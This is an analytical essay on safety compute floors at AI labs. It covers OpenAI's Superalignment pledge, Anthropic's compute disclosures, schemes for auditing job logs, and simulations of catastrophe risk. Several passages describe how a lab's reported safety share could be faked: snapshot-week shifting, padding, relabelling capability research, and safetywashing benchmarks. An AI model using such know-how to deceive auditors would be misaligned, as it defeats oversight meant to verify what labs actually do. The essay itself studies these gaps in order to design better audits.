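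Leike criticized the company more openly than departing employees usually do, writing in a series of posts that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike. They said the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach with more emphasis on testing the models then in development and less on theoretical work about future ones. Their reply, as Kahn reports it, contained no compute figures.

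That change of emphasis affects what a lab would count toward a safety floor. A company has commercial reasons to test a model it is about to sell, and would do much of that testing anyway. Under a 20% floor that defined safety broadly, OpenAI could have disbanded the Superalignment team and still met the requirement by counting product testing.

The evidence that OpenAI fell short comes from several anonymous sources who agreed on the main point, and Leike's public posts fit their account. The sources had credible reasons to stay anonymous, because OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that the company had never used it, and that OpenAI was changing the paperwork. Such agreements make an unaudited pledge harder to check, because the public depends on insiders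 to report a shortfall.

The evidence about why the team was short of compute is weaker. Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and the staff revolted. Another said it had existed from the start. Kahn also has no figures on how often OpenAI refused other teams, and in a company short of chips, most teams may have requests refused fairly often. Whichever account is right, the team's compute depended on its leaders' influence and a quarterly negotiation, which a fixed share was supposed to prevent.

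It also isn't clear that about 25 people could have used a fifth of the 2023 fleet well. They wanted more compute than they got, so somewhat more would probably have produced more research. But if they couldn't have used the full amount well, strictly enforcing the 20% would have encouraged padding.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have relabelled or padded anything to reach 20%. It had no need to, because nobody could penalise it for missing the target. The case is good evidence that a lab can easily neglect a pledge with no definition, timetable or audit, but it tells us little about how a lab would respond to an enforced floor, which it would have to meet through relabelling, padding or real safety work.

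The timing of the rewards probably made neglect of the pledge more likely. OpenAI's announcement was also a recruitment notice, and a promise of 20% would have impressed candidates and the public immediately, while OpenAI would have to pay for it gradually out of later quarterly budgets.

### The pledge since May 2024

OpenAI is not known to have published how much of the promised compute it has delivered, or to have formally withdrawn the promise. The four years run until July 2027, so on the loosest reading OpenAI hasn't broken the promise yet. In the example of a fleet that doubles every year, a company that had delivered nothing so far could still provide all 20 units in the final year by using 2.5% of its compute. OpenAI's other teams may already have used that much. This reading is generous and certainly not what the Superalignment team had expected, but the promise's wording makes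 it hard to rule out.

A safety floor could avoid most of this ambiguity by applying to current compute and requiring quarterly reports. It may also need a penalty. Most large Indian companies missed the country's social spending minimum in its first year, when those that fell short still only had to explain why.

The most prominent new voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, doesn't set a share or amount of compute for safety research. According to Gan, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Internal teams check that the controls work, independent auditors assess them, and a committee of the board oversees the results. The accord gives outsiders more to check than OpenAI's pledge did, but a company could keep every promise in it while cutting its safety research.

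### What the published figures measure

There is no public data series that tracks each lab's safety spending over time. The table lists the main figures available for OpenAI and Anthropic, including several that aren't about safety but help interpret those that are.

| Figure | Lab and period | What it counts | Divided by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, promised | OpenAI, from July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment, by any team | Compute secured by July 2023 | OpenAI |
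| About 25 people | OpenAI, May 2024 | Remaining Superalignment staff | No total given | Kahn |
| About 75%, then about 50% | OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | All research and development | Compute spending | Epoch AI estimates, cited by Gan |
| About 60% | Anthropic, 2025 | All research and development | Compute spending | Epoch AI estimate, cited by Gan |
| At most 38%, then at most 27% | Anthropic, 2025 and the first half of 2026 | Serving paying customers | Compute spending | Securities filing, cited by Gan |
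| About 6% | Anthropic, 13–20 July 2026 | Safety research, narrowly defined | Research and development compute | Anthropic's estimate, reported by IT之家 |

Anthropic's 6% may be a larger share of its total than OpenAI's 20% pledge now is of OpenAI's. If OpenAI's fleet has doubled every year, the most generous version of its promise now amounts to 2.5% of its total compute. Anthropic's 6% would be about 4.4% of its total if everything except serving paying customers was research, and about 3% if a third of that went to free users and other internal uses. These conversions are rough, since they mix a share of compute in one week with a share of dollars over six months.

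The staff number is even harder to use because it covers one team after several departures and leaves out the people who worked on the safety of existing products. Counting a lab's safety publications instead would favour labs that publish a lot, and the publications listed on a company blog are very different from those in an index of academic papers.

Anthropic's 6% is still the best figure available because it has a stated period and denominator. According to IT之家, the company says the estimate is conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers. But the figure is self-reported, covers only eight days, and is based on what Gan calls best-effort labels.

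Safety's share of compute over a short period can be misleading even if every label is correct. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of research compute on safety and 94 on everything else, then starts a large training run that needs another 50 units. Safety's share falls from 6% to 4%, although the safety researchers' work hasn't changed. The share would rise in a week between two large runs.

There is little reason to suspect that Anthropic inflated the number, because it had no required share to meet in July and a narrow definition makes its effort look smaller. A safety floor might give labs a reason to inflate their numbers. A lab like the one in Larsen and Dean's example could double its reported safety share by adding its classifiers, and raise it further by counting some of the work that serves both purposes.

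Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, and news reports disagree about what it means. IT之家 describes it as the share of compute for AI research done by AI that goes to safety. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research compute that goes to AI research done by AI, which would not measure safety's share at all. At least one of them has probably misread Anthropic. Percentages like this are easy to misread, which is a good reason to print the numerator and denominator next to each one.

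The company published these measurements in September 2026, days after Amodei called on the leading labs to slow down together. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying that it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Total compute is verifiable because a data centre's capacity is hard to hide, but it is less clear that outsiders can verify the share that goes to safety. For now, they have to trust Anthropic's account of that share. The company plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

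### One pool of chips

Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in the registration statement it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The company directs this pool among research, model development, customers and internal uses, and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". This is quite different from a separate safety cluster whose chips an inspector could count. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, when the registration had still not taken effect.

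In a pool like this, the same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and run a safety experiment at night. This makes a required share easier to meet, because a lab can move compute to safety research without building anything. The flexibility has limits, since the filing warns that some leased or dedicated equipment might be poorly suited to the company's needs.

It also makes a share easier to fake for a short time. A lab that gave safety research 25% of its compute during one inspected week each quarter, and 4% in the other twelve, would average 5.6%. Continuous records would reveal this, but a snapshot of the inspected week wouldn't. And if a company plans its compute only as a total, the labels on individual jobs may be the only evidence of what each chip was used for. Gan concludes that labs don't yet keep the accounts needed to audit compute shares.

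Compute figures leave out some of what a lab gives up for safety. Anthropic says in the filing that it has delayed releases and initially limited who could use some models so that its safety measures could keep up. The revenue lost to a month's delay might far exceed the cost of a safety experiment, but it wouldn't count towards a floor. Mowshowitz thinks the filing as a whole plays down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety. That may be partly because the filing is written for investors, who don't usually like to read that a company plans to forgo income.

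### The AI Safety Index and promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, grades the main labs in its AI Safety Index. The July 2026 edition gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

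Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on published policies, research and company disclosures. The grades therefore can't be used to measure the share of spending that goes to safety. A lab could improve its grade by publishing a better policy without devoting more compute or staff to safety, and a lab that did good safety work without publicizing it might score badly.

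The institute also sends the companies a survey, which five of the nine completed in 2026 and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. A survey could in principle collect comparable figures on staff and compute, but only those that labs are willing to make public. In an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) told companies not to include confidential information because it planned to publish all answers in full.

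Mistral objected to the index, telling Axios that its grading penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add whatever safety controls they need. It also said it was risky for a handful of companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. The panel isn't neutral, since several of its members are prominent researchers and advocates who have warned about the dangers of advanced AI for years. A different panel might have graded more leniently.

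The index is more useful as a record of whether labs keep their promises. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". This finding depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare an old policy with a new one. Axios' story includes no reply from the four companies on this point.

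A lab might have a respectable reason for such a change. If its rivals won't stop, pausing alone may lose it the lead without making anyone safer. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing along these lines, to mean that the company will let evaluators in unilaterally but that other steps to slow AI down have to apply to the whole industry. The same reasoning would apply sooner to a voluntary compute share, because a lab that promises 25% of its compute has to set it aside every quarter from the start, whereas a promise to pause requires nothing until the lab's models reach the threshold.

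## Measuring compute: can an auditor separate safety work from capability work?

When a lab runs all its work on one pool of chips, it can show how much compute went to safety only by recording what each job was for. Larsen and Dean published the most detailed plan for such records in November 2026, a week after Lifland proposed verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). Their system could probably show fairly accurately how much compute a lab used for customers and how much for research. Separating safety research from capability research is much harder, and the margin of error they are aiming for may be larger than all the compute a lab now uses for safety research.

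### From job logs to a published percentage

The lab starts by logging every job on its chips, including the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. For research, the log also names the owner and links to the code and datasets. For customers' requests, it lists the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the lab will train on any of that text. It also includes the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids the lab to keep one. When an AI agent inside the lab launches a research job, the log links the job to the agent.

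Auditors need these details because the way a lab uses a chip no longer reveals much about what the work is for. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, explains that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Labs now also use a lot of compute to generate training data and to teach models to reason. Generating data means running a finished model, as answering a customer does.

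The next step is to convert the chips into a common unit. Larsen and Dean's sample log includes two Nvidia chips, one from Google and one from Amazon, and they would have each lab publish its conversion ratios. No ratio is right for every job. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but can move data in and out of memory about 43% faster, which often matters more when running a large model. Suppose a lab does its safety research on 25 H200s and everything else on 75 H100s. Safety's share is 25% if the ratio reflects arithmetic speed and 32% if it reflects memory speed. If the lab publishes its ratio, outsiders can at least redo the calculation.

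AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work, and the lab estimates how much compute was idle. The table below shows the result for Larsen and Dean's hypothetical lab, with and without a cap.

| Use of compute | Without a cap | Under a 20% capability cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the lab later trains on | 2% | about 1% |
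| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that feeds into training counts as capability compute, so this lab starts at 66%, not 64%.

Larsen and Dean suggest publishing a report like this every two weeks, along with the methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The report would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category were capability research, a sample of 30 would include some of it 96% of the time. If the fraction were 2%, the chance would be 45%. But after a year of reports, nearly every sizeable project would have been chosen at least once. A mislabelled project would then go undetected only if its description didn't reveal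 that it was capability research, so the quality of the descriptions matters more than the size of the sample.

Finally, an outside auditor checks the report. Lifland divides this into two jobs: checking the lab's claims about how it used the compute the auditor can see, and confirming that the lab has no other compute.

### What a 6% error would do to a floor

Larsen and Dean don't think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because labs would have strong reasons to exploit its gaps. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. That figure is a forecast for their own design, which no lab is known to have adopted.

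If the 6% means 6 points of a lab's total compute, the effect depends heavily on the size of the required share.

| Rule | What the lab reports | What it might really be doing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% safety floor | 5% | No safety research at all |
| 25% safety floor | 25% | 19% |
| 20% capability cap | 20% | 26% |

A 5% floor would be nearly unenforceable. A 25% floor would still guarantee 19%, nearly five times the non-capability research in the example, and a regulator who wanted to be sure of 25% could require 31%. If the 6% is instead a fraction of the amount the lab reports, the problem would be much smaller, because a reported 5% would mean at least 4.7%.

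The first interpretation is probably the better guide, because safety research is a much smaller category than the capability research that can be mistaken for it. Suppose auditors mistake 5% of each kind of research in the example for the other kind. They count about 3.2 percentage points of capability research as safety, and 0.2 points of safety research as capability. The lab then reports 7% instead of 4%, and almost half of what it reports isn't safety research.

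The Anthropic estimate that EconoTimes reported, perhaps 4% of the company's total compute, has the same weakness. An error of 6 percentage points would be larger than the entire share the company counted.

To enforce a cap, as in VCAD, an auditor only has to separate capability research from everything else. To enforce a floor, the auditor must also separate safety research from harmless product development and other non-capability work, so the error could exceed 6%.

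### Why doubtful work counts as capability research

Westover and Sheffield want a definition that lets a regulator slow AI progress by restricting the compute it covers, even if companies redescribe their work to fall outside it. They also want it to be simple enough that experts agree on how it classifies a project, even when they disagree about how useful the project is.

Counting everything a lab does would meet all these conditions. Westover and Sheffield allow exemptions to leave labs some compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both if auditors find them too hard to apply. A capability cap could still work without the safety exemption, but a safety floor couldn't,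 because nothing would count towards it.

Counting doubtful work as capability research is sensible under a cap, because a lab has reason to contest a mistake that hurts it but will keep quiet about one that helps it. Under a floor, the same rule gives doubtful work no credit towards the minimum. This prevents a lot of relabelling, but it also discourages research that improves both safety and capabilities, which may include some of the most useful safety work.

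Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That is fine for a floor, because a lab can't fill 25% of its compute with tiny jobs, but it is riskier for a cap. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading models and estimated the compute needed to develop each. Even a limit of eight H100 chips could have allowed about half of them to be developed, so an auditor who ignored small experiments would have missed many of these improvements. The compute needed for the most demanding innovations roughly doubles each year, so small experiments may matter less in future.

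An auditor would have far fewer jobs to classify under IFP's scheme, which singles out dangerous kinds of automated AI research. But a list of dangerous activities doesn't identify safety research, so it would do little to help enforce a minimum share for safety.

### Work that is both

Under Larsen and Dean's test, work counts as capability research if it improves capabilities at all. They say the exact boundary isn't very important as long as labs can't use exempt compute to make large capability gains, but the test is often awkward to apply to actual research.

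Training on human feedback is one of the easier cases to classify. A model learns from people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop the method to teach AI systems what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Under Larsen and Dean's test, the method counts as capability research, however many harmful answers it prevents. A floor that counted it as safety work would mostly reward labs for finishing their products.

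Most interpretability research produces explanations of what happens inside a model, not stronger models. But this work can also help people build models. The designers of H3, a 2022 language model architecture, tested their ideas on tasks adapted from interpretability research. A strict reading of "any positive effect" could exclude the whole field because of what other people might do with its findings. It would be more sensible to ask what a job is designed to produce and whether the lab uses the results in its next training run.

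Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, usually leave the model unchanged. But testers sometimes train a model further to find out the most it can do, and a lab can reuse the test tasks to train its next model. The VCAD logs would help here because they link research jobs to datasets. If the tasks from a hacking test were used in a training run, the auditor could reclassify the work as capability work.

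If monitoring counted as safety work, a company could meet a safety floor without employing any safety researchers. In Larsen and Dean's example, there is about one unit of safeguard classifiers for every five units of customer traffic, with or without the cap. A company that only served customers would therefore report a safety share of about 17%, well above a 5% or 10% floor. Larsen and Dean report classifiers separately, so a regulator could at least exclude them.

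The hardest case may be AI systems that do safety research. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to build an automated alignment researcher, but a system that can design and run safety experiments could do much the same for capability research. Training the system should therefore count as capability research, while the hours it spends on safety experiments could count as safety research. Auditors could follow the links between agents and jobs to see where those hours went. This method fails when an agent writes a tool that both safety and capability researchers will use, because nobody knows within two weeks which group will use it more.

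Whether a fixed share is worth having also depends on how well auditors handle work that serves both safety and capabilities. In Gan's simulations, committing early to a constant share has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

An auditor might try to avoid these judgements by looking at results. A project that raised a model's safety scores without changing its capability scores would be hard to call capability research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether existing safety benchmarks could support that kind of claim.

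They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge. They combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, a statistical method. This score captured about three-quarters of the differences between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

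The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A lab could therefore expect better scores on both just by building a more capable model, and might then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. On MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful behaviour in text-based games, the correlation was about −0.5, so more capable models tended to do worse. For calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one common measure followed capability closely and another barely did.

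A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability, since a model that understands more may also make better moral judgements. But a lab shouldn't get credit towards a safety floor for an improvement that ordinary capability research would have produced anyway.

The correlations compare finished models available in 2024, so an auditor can't use them to determine what a particular experiment contributed. Later researchers have tried to build tests whose scores won't improve with capability alone. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) first establishes what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to say something else. Larger models knew more but weren't more honest. A lab could reasonably present a better score on a test like this as safety progress. Much safety research has no such test, though, especially when its purpose is to find problems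 that nobody has thought of yet.

### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project would make labs publish whatever they do with the safety compute, so that auditors mostly wouldn't have to decide whether research counts as safety or capability work. The auditor would mainly check that the lab published the work. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, inspired the idea.

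Having to share results with competitors weakens a lab's incentive to do capability research but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose $10 million of compute would produce a training improvement worth $50 million to the lab if it stayed secret, or $15 million if rivals had it too. A safety experiment of the same size is worth $1 million to the lab. The floor forces the lab to spend the $10 million on published research either way, so the lab still gains more from the training improvement. The rule works as intended only if helping competitors would hurt the lab enough to bring the $15 million below $1 million. That might be true of a major discovery, but probably not of an improvement that works best with the lab's own unpublished code.

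Publication also spreads any capability gains. If three equally large labs each published gains worth the 5% of compute that the AI Futures Project assumes, and those gains did not overlap, each lab would benefit from gains worth 15% of compute. In practice many discoveries would overlap, so 15% is an upper limit.

Labs will want to keep some details secret. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, some exceptions would be approved in advance, and researchers could ask auditors for other redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability progress was disclosed.

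A recent outside review suggests how hard labs might push for redactions. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A publication rule depends on labs releasing that kind of information. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, a safeguard worth copying.

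METR's review covered Anthropic's research in general, and a lab might accept more openness about experiments it planned from the start to publish. But the lab would then have a reason to plan experiments that involve few secrets. For example, it might test a new way of supervising AI on last year's model, using simplified code. The results could be sound and still not apply to its newest systems.

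Some findings are also dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a monitoring system fails could help attackers until labs fix the weakness. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives possible misuse as one reason the company can't share all its safety information publicly. An auditor could count the compute toward the minimum immediately and let the lab delay publication until it had fixed the problem, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

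Filler may be the hardest problem, since a lab can publish thousands of trivial variations on one experiment without lying about any of them. Under a 25% floor, a lab with $16 billion of compute would have to publish work using $4 billion of compute each year. If the average experiment used $1 million of compute, that would mean about 77 experiments a week from one company. Outside researchers couldn't read them all closely, though AI systems could help pick out the repetitive ones. An auditor could also ask the lab to explain, before each large experiment, why it couldn't answer the same question with a tenth of the compute.

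The AI Futures Project considers another version of the floor competitive with this one. Labs would keep their safety research private, and auditors would check that it was safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much each lab could gain by using any capability insights in its own models, so that the regulator could adjust the floor. Researchers could work on the latest systems without giving away secrets. But the auditors would have to classify mixed research after all, and estimate the value of discoveries that nobody had used yet.

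### Giving the compute away

If a lab met the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, the auditor would have less to classify, since the lab wouldn't choose the experiments. The regulator would still have to decide which organisations qualify. It would also have to count only the hours those organisations use, or a lab could get credit for offering chips when nobody wanted them.

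The amounts are very large for nonprofits. If one outside researcher can make good use of $1 million of compute a year, $4 billion would supply 4,000 researchers for a year. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed. Donations might therefore work well for a few percentage points of a floor but not for all of it, at least until many more people enter the field.

Outside researchers would also need access to the lab's unreleased models to study them. With chips alone, they could work on models that anyone can download. That work might still be valuable, because they wouldn't need a lab's permission to publish it.

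Donations of compute from labs could compromise the organisations best placed to audit them. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A nonprofit that got most of its compute from one lab wouldn't meet that standard. Labs could instead contribute to a shared pool, and a committee they didn't control could decide who got the compute.

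### Who would check the figures

The AI Futures Project suggests several possible auditors, including a government agency, representatives of other AI companies, and private firms certified by the government, much as the government approves the bodies that accredit colleges. An auditor might receive answers to a fixed set of questions, the same access to internal systems as an employee, or equipment that measures network traffic in the data centre. VCAD seems to require at least employee-level access, because the auditor has to open logs and see what the code does.

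Anthropic has shown that a lab may agree to this. In October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the accord's pledge to use independent auditors or evaluators doesn't amount to an audit of compute shares. Anthropic's plan to let evaluators monitor its compute measurements comes closer, though the company also gives compute information as an example of what can be too commercially sensitive to publish. A detailed public report every two weeks would be a big change. Lifland would like the reports to be public but thinks it matters more that auditors verify them.

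Voluntary access can also end when a lab changes its mind. The legal requirement for embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would prevent that.

Finding hidden compute is closer to ordinary accounting than to reading research code. An auditor would compare the logs with chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes outside estimates of the compute used by five of the largest developers. The compute a developer uses can differ greatly from what it owns, because some developers mostly rent. A lab that reported a total far below such an estimate would need to explain the difference.

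These estimates are too rough to reveal a small hidden cluster, but that hardly matters under a floor, because hiding 4 of 100 units of compute reduces a 25% requirement by only one unit. Under a capability cap, a developer could use all 4 hidden units for capability research, and Barnett's findings suggest that much smaller amounts can be useful.

Who pays the auditor may matter as much as what the auditor can see. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less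 likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Emissions are much easier to measure than the purpose of an AI experiment, so the rechecks might work less well at a lab, but central payment would be just as easy to arrange.

AI systems could do some of the checking. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI auditor could read confidential records, report its conclusion and then have its memory erased. But the most capable AI auditors would probably come from the companies being audited, so a regulator should at least avoid using a lab's own model to check that lab.

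### What happens if a lab misreports

Larsen and Dean want labs to publish the figures where false statements carry a penalty. They would start with California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework and protects certain employees who report serious risks. If a lab wrote regular compute disclosures into its framework, a false report could break the law.

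The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies. At a lab that spends $16 billion a year on compute, one percentage point is worth $160 million a year. Even if every fortnightly report were a separate violation, the fines would total at most $26 million a year. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which would cover many disputes about mixed research. A lab can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why.

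For these reasons Larsen and Dean want to move the disclosures into financial reports or direct regulation as soon as possible. Executives can be personally liable for misleading investors, and shareholders can sue. Shareholders would still have to show that the error mattered to investors, which could be difficult if the lab overstated its safety research while earning more money than expected.

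Besides deliberate lying by executives, Larsen and Dean worry about staff who mislead the company's own leadership and labs that drift into favourable classifications without intending to deceive. They expect two areas to be especially vulnerable, work done on compute outside the company and capability research classified as something else. They recommend that each report state explicitly that the company is doing neither. A chief executive who had to sign such a statement would probably order some internal checks first. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how much compute goes to customers. Staff would be less reliable witnesses on the share of compute used for safety, since two honest researchers could disagree about whether their own project counts.

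## Simulations: fixed shares compared with other limits

No lab has worked under a required share, so estimates of how one would affect AI risk have to come from models. Gan calculates how far extra safety compute might lower the chance of a catastrophe, and who should give up that compute. The AI Futures Project estimates the time that minimums or a cap would gain. Both assume that a lab really uses its compute as the rule requires.

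### A regulator with two limits

Gan starts with a lab that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its AI can already do all the lab's programming. At full speed, the lab needs 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The probability that people permanently lose control of AI during those months is 75%.

A regulator wants to lower that probability but faces two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the lab.

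Capabilities advance with the square root of research compute, so a lab that halves its research share slows down by about 29%. This delays the endpoint by only 4.1 months, because the lab's total compute doubles every six months. Safety knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The first half is what the lab learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The danger each month is

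(danger from time + danger from progress) × e^(−knowledge)

The danger from time grows the longer people use a dangerous system, because it has more chances to cause a disaster. The danger from progress comes from training each stronger model, and training more slowly doesn't change the total danger from progress. Slowing down therefore exposes people to each system for longer, but it also gives safety researchers more time to learn before the next one arrives.

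### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

If the compute for safety comes from customers' share, every new capability arrives on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models and for the chips that the lab will free when it reaches the endpoint and stops capability research.

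The better source depends on how much of that freed compute customers could use. At the 11.5% limit, Gan finds that customers should give up all the compute if they could use more than 63.5% of the lab's total after the endpoint, and that capability research should contribute too if they could not. In the main case customers could use 95%, so all of it comes from them.

| Rule | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe | Same rule, if full speed means 25% |
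|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Best constant share | 14.8% | 58% | 16% |
| Best share in twelve steps | Over a third, falling to 5% | 51% | 14% |

The best results come from spending heavily on safety early. Safety knowledge gained early protects people for longer, and customers lose less because the lab's models and chips are less useful to them at that stage. A constant share achieves about 17 of the 24 points of reduction.

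This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it later. The project expects time to be more valuable later, partly because smarter AI systems could help with safety research. Gan's calculation partly allows for this. In it, the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute can rise only if safety research becomes at least 3.16 times as productive over the 18 months. Someone who expects AI to make safety researchers ten times as productive could reasonably reject the early start. Starting low is also more practical, because auditors would have no experience of enforcing a minimum above a third.

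The result that customers should give up the compute doesn't hold for every lab. Gan finds that when capability research uses more than 64% of a lab's compute, it should contribute to the extra safety compute regardless of how much customers could use later. Paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. However, the other 73% also includes free users and some safety work.

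### Which numbers are assumptions

The AI Futures Project chose the 18 months, the 75% and the 12-month limit by judgement for a worked example. Gan assumed the 50/5/45 split, the square roots, and a tenfold rise in both research speed and the quality of customer service by the endpoint. The doubling of compute every six months matches Anthropic's recent spending, and Gan calls it a fast case.

The results depend most on how well safety research is assumed to work. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict regulation based on risk assessments could reduce the probability from 75% to around 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match, so the model can't be evidence that safety research works. With this assumption, the best customer-funded rule gives 51%. It gives 43% if the pause would have reduced the probability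 to 30%, and 58% if the pause would have reduced it only to 50%.

The main case also assumes that the danger ends when the lab reaches the endpoint. In a version where the danger continues, the probability of catastrophe is 99.25% with a constant share chosen in advance and 99.98% at full speed.

### Committing early, and the problem of mixed research

A legislature would have to choose a percentage before anyone knew how well safety research works. Gan represents this uncertainty with 13 versions of the model. In one, safety research is a quarter as productive, and in another, knowledge about today's systems partly stops applying to stronger ones. The regulator picks a single constant split for all 13, and Gan compares it with the best constant split for each version.

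In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, committing early raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. That supports a fixed share, because uncertainty about the productivity of safety research is then little reason to wait.

In the other three versions, each unit of safety compute also advances capabilities as much as 0.2 units of capability research would. Committing early can then lose 5.9 points, even at the 11.5% limit. This loss is mostly a missed opportunity, because capabilities arrive sooner than the regulator expected. Customers therefore lose less, and the regulator could have required more safety compute within the same limits. The regulator could avoid the whole loss by knowing about the spillover in advance, but knowing that safety research was weak would not reduce it.

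Relabelling makes this problem worse. In Gan's versions with spillover, a safety project does some capability work in addition to all its safety work, whereas a relabelled project does only capability work. Both speed up capabilities with compute that is counted as safety. The regulator most needs to know by how much, but a lab that relabels has a strong incentive to hide this.

Gan doesn't calculate the effect of relabelling, but the same equations can give a rough estimate. Suppose the rule requires a constant 14.8% for safety, customers give up the extra compute as before, and the lab secretly uses part of the reported safety compute for capability research.

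| Part of the reported safety compute that is relabelled | Real safety share | Real capability share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 50.0% | 58% |
| One-fifth | 11.8% | 53.0% | 63% |
| Half | 7.4% | 57.4% | 72% |
| Everything added because of the rule | 5.0% | 59.8% | 77% |

The rule stops helping when the lab relabels about 60% of what it reports. Above that share, customers give up compute and the danger is greater than with no rule. If the lab relabelled 24%, the average among Chinese firms that joined the research tax programme, the probability would be about 64%, so the rule would keep most of its benefit.

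### How much time a share would gain

The AI Futures Project applies its minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety once AI can do all of a lab's programming. Counting the spillover it assumes from safety research, the effective capability share is 10%.

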